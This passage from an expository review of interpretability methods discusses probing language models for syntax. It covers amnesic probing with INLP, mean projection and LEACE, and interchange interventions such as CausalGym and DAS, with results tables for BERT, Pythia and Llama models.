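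Training with the new distance probably worked better because the distance levels off. When ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ² is 1, 2 or 4, the squared distance is 1.26, 1.73 or 1.96, and it can never exceed 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs of words that are close together, which matter most for finding edges. The rank correlation, which also counts distant pairs, improved in only three of the six languages.

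Saurez and colleagues give a clearer example of information encoded non-linearly. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and gave it an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. In one run, the model got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same vectors got only about 20%. The vectors must have contained the information, because the model's output step was using it. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

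A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored 62% to 75%. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. A probe for grammatical subjects could fail in the same way if a model mainly tracked who performed the action, since the performer is not the subject of a passive sentence.

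## Whether models use the information that probes find

A property that a probe can accurately detect may have no effect on the model's predictions. To test for an effect, researchers change or remove the property in the embedding and check whether the model's output changes.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks trained only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Others trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense in both kinds of network, and ran the same test for the number (singular or plural) of subjects and objects.

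The probes did almost equally well in both cases. In one type of network, where chance accuracy was 50%, probes for tense scored 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it varied. For subject number, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the pretrained static embeddings that the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can also pick up noise. They trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, even though it had nothing to do with the answer.

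The study shows that a probe's accuracy can be the same whether or not a property is useful for the network's task. It doesn't show that language models ignore tense and number, because these help to predict words in ordinary text. None of the study's networks was a transformer, and their task was much narrower than predicting words.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's embeddings and measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing one direction may not erase a property, because other directions can carry the same information. Suppose "bank" as a subject has the vector (10, 1, 1), with its grammatical role stored in both the second and third numbers. If a probe uses only the second number, removing that direction gives (10, 0, 1), and a new probe can still read the role from the third.

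The researchers therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal. It trains a linear classifier for the property, removes every direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the rows of W are the classifier's directions, and none is redundant, each round replaces a vector h with

h′ = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh

Then Wh′ = 0, so the old classifier gives every token the same scores. The process stops when a new classifier does at most one point better than always choosing the most common label.

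In one version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid a word from BERT, removed a property from the last-layer vector at that position, and had BERT's output step predict the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random control |
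|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2% | 11.4% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3% | 13.2% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing it harmed performance far more than removing random directions did. The result for dependency labels doesn't show whether BERT uses syntactic role. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions, which can't all be independent, destroys nearly all the information in the vectors, whatever the directions represent.

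A second control supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This restored accuracy to 59.5% for fine part of speech but only to 20.5% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must also have removed a lot of other information.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the model hardly uses. In BERT's last layer, a probe identified them with accuracy about 25 points higher than always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information lowered BERT's own accuracy by only about one point. Removing it from some middle layers lowered accuracy more, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier.

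Removing part-of-speech information also affected some words more than others. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one case the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". This makes sense, because knowing that the next word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict how important a property is to the model. When BERT could see the word, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the fall in word prediction was close to zero across the six properties. But raw accuracy is a poor measure of how readable a property is. The probe for types of name scored highest, although always choosing the most common label would have done nearly as well. If we replace raw accuracy with the improvement over that baseline,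 the rank correlation is about 0.77.

Neither correlation is strong evidence, because there are only six properties, and ranking them by the fall in word prediction gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The researchers warn against comparing the importance of different properties for this reason. The result for phrase boundaries supports their point better than the correlation does.

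### Removing less of the vector

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of this study with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of the vectors with that label. For dependency labels, this means 41 directions instead of several hundred. LEACE also removes few directions, and comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. These are the percentages of hidden words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the random control in brackets:

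| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 17.0 (9.2) | 44.6 (56.7) | 48.2 (56.5) |
| Fine part of speech | 13.9 (4.7) | 34.2 (56.7) | 37.6 (56.6) |
| Coarse part of speech | 33.3 (54.3) | 48.6 (56.9) | 50.4 (56.7) |

With INLP, removing random directions now did more harm than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech, so the original result for fine part of speech didn't replicate. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more harm than the control. BERT therefore seems to use dependency labels when it predicts words, but removing them lowers performance by about 9 to 12 points, compared with 52 in the original study.

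Some of those 9 to 12 points may be due to part of speech rather than syntactic role, because removing dependency labels also removes much of the information about part of speech. Articles, for example, nearly always have the same dependency label. Removing part of speech first, and dependency labels afterwards, would separate the two effects.

The random control also changes the vectors too little. After mean projection removed the dependency labels, the altered vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals, compared with 0.97 after 41 random directions were removed. A fairer control would change the vectors as much as mean projection does. Giving the labels back helps with this problem. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that doing so after mean projection raised accuracy to about 65%, which is above the original 57%, presumably because the correct label is itself a useful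 hint.

### Swapping a property between sentences

Instead of removing a property, researchers can replace its value with the value from another sentence. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, did this in the Pythia models for 29 linguistic tasks. One task uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which "is" should follow, and "The authors near the senators", which "are" should follow. If b is a vector from the first sentence, s is the matching vector from the second, and a is a direction of length 1 that is supposed to carry number, the altered vector is

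b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

If b = (4, 1), s = (5, −1) and a = (0, 1), then b′ = (4, −1). The second number now comes from the plural sentence, and the first is unchanged. If the model uses this direction for agreement, it should now favour "are". The size of the effect is

effect = ln [ (p(is) / p(are) before) × (p(are) / p(is) after) ]

If the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.2, and the swap reverses them, the effect is ln(3 × 3) ≈ 2.2. An effect of zero means the swap didn't change the odds.

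Arora and colleagues compared several ways of finding the direction. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), tries to find the direction that changes the output most. Such a search might force almost any output, so they added a control in which the model had to produce "dog" and "give" instead of the correct words. These are the average effects in Pythia-6.9B, taken at the best position in each layer:

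| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.42 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 30. The probe was trained only to classify vectors, without access to the model's output, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. DAS had a much larger effect, but subtracting the control removes about three quarters of it. DAS even had an effect in an untrained model.

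*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) used DAS in a way that makes this flexibility less of a problem. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. A full stop can follow "liked" here, whereas "I know that the man liked" needs another word, such as "him".

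The researchers learned a direction from some filler-gap constructions and tested it on others, in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For example, a direction learned from questions might make the model predict a full stop rather than "him" after "It was clear that the man liked". One control tested subject–verb agreement. The other used ordinary verbs with and without objects, with the same two possible continuations.

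In single-clause sentences, the directions affected new filler-gap constructions significantly more than they affected either control, at every position tested. A direction that only promoted full stops would have worked on the second control too. The models therefore seem to use something that different constructions share, which is better evidence of abstract syntax than success on a single construction.

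But the shared information isn't purely syntactic. Even within one construction, the effect was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, although "who" and "what" work the same way grammatically here. It also transferred poorly from sentences with one clause to sentences with two. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a small model trained on about 100 million words. Its results suggest that questions share a mechanism with sentences such as "The author, the teacher liked", but that the mechanism depends on the particular words.

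These studies concern grammar, so they can't show whether models rely more on syntax or on meaning. The closest experiments on meaning, which also changed the model's own output, made Llama 2 7B translate a different word and Llama 3.1 8B place an Indian city in Japan.

### Judging by the output or by another probe

Some researchers judge an intervention only by running a second probe on the altered vector. Li and Subramani did this with a classifier when they steered inflection, and Acevedo and colleagues did it with probes after removing centroids in DeepSeek-V3. This is weaker evidence because it shows that the vector changed but not that the model responds to the change.

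A second probe can still help check whether the intervention worked as intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, combined both kinds of test on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys [hidden verb] the door". They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of "keys". Separate probes measured completeness (how fully the subject's number changed) and preservation (how little the other noun's number changed). Reliability is the harmonic mean of these two scores.

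At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation, a reliability of 0.46. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the vector across to the opposite grammatical number instead of removing number. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation, a reliability of 0.83. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and at most strengths AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero. BERT's choice of verb therefore depends heavily on information that linear classifiers can find, although the preservation score of 0.72 means that AlterRep also disturbed the other noun's number.

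A change in output isn't always good evidence either. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tested agreement in Llama 3 8B with a method that needs no probe to find the direction. It moves the vector in whichever direction most raises the score of "are" over "is". At the last layer, this direction is simply

d = w_are − w_is

where each w is the vector that the output step uses to score that word. Moving far enough along d is bound to change the verb, whether or not the model normally relies on the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues therefore also used probes to check that the subject's number had changed and that other properties had not. By this measure, their method was more reliable than earlier ones.

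### Missed copies and unnatural vectors

An intervention can also fail because the model stores the property in a form that linear methods miss. Suppose two coordinates of an embedding have the same sign for singular nouns, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs for plural nouns, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so mean projection removes nothing. No linear probe can separate the groups either, but an MLP layer could still compute whether a noun is singular or plural.

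One check is to train a non-linear probe on the altered vectors, and another is to test whether later layers recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. So if removing a property from an early layer doesn't affect the output, the model may have rebuilt the property in later layers. Canby and colleagues also found that non-linear interventions were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep, a linear intervention, was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

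The altered vector may also be unlike any the model normally produces, which could change the output by itself. Canby and colleagues point out that removing number from "boy" gives a vector that matches no English noun, since every noun is either singular or plural. Changing the number from singular to plural gives a vector that corresponds to "boys", which may be why methods that swap a value did better than methods that remove it.

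Even swapping values between real vectors can produce an unnatural one. Lee and colleagues list studies in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represented the days of the week as points on a circle. If Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97), replacing only Tuesday's first number with Wednesday's produces (−0.22, 0.78), which lies inside the circle and represents no day. Swapping both numbers avoids this problem, and comparing the altered vectors with real ones would reveal it.

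The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer and word position where it is made. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" makes "any" a possible next word. Arora and colleagues found that Pythia-1B carries this information at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. Intervening on "that" in a late layer could therefore have no effect even though the model uses the information, so a negative result is convincing only if researchers have tested every layer and position.
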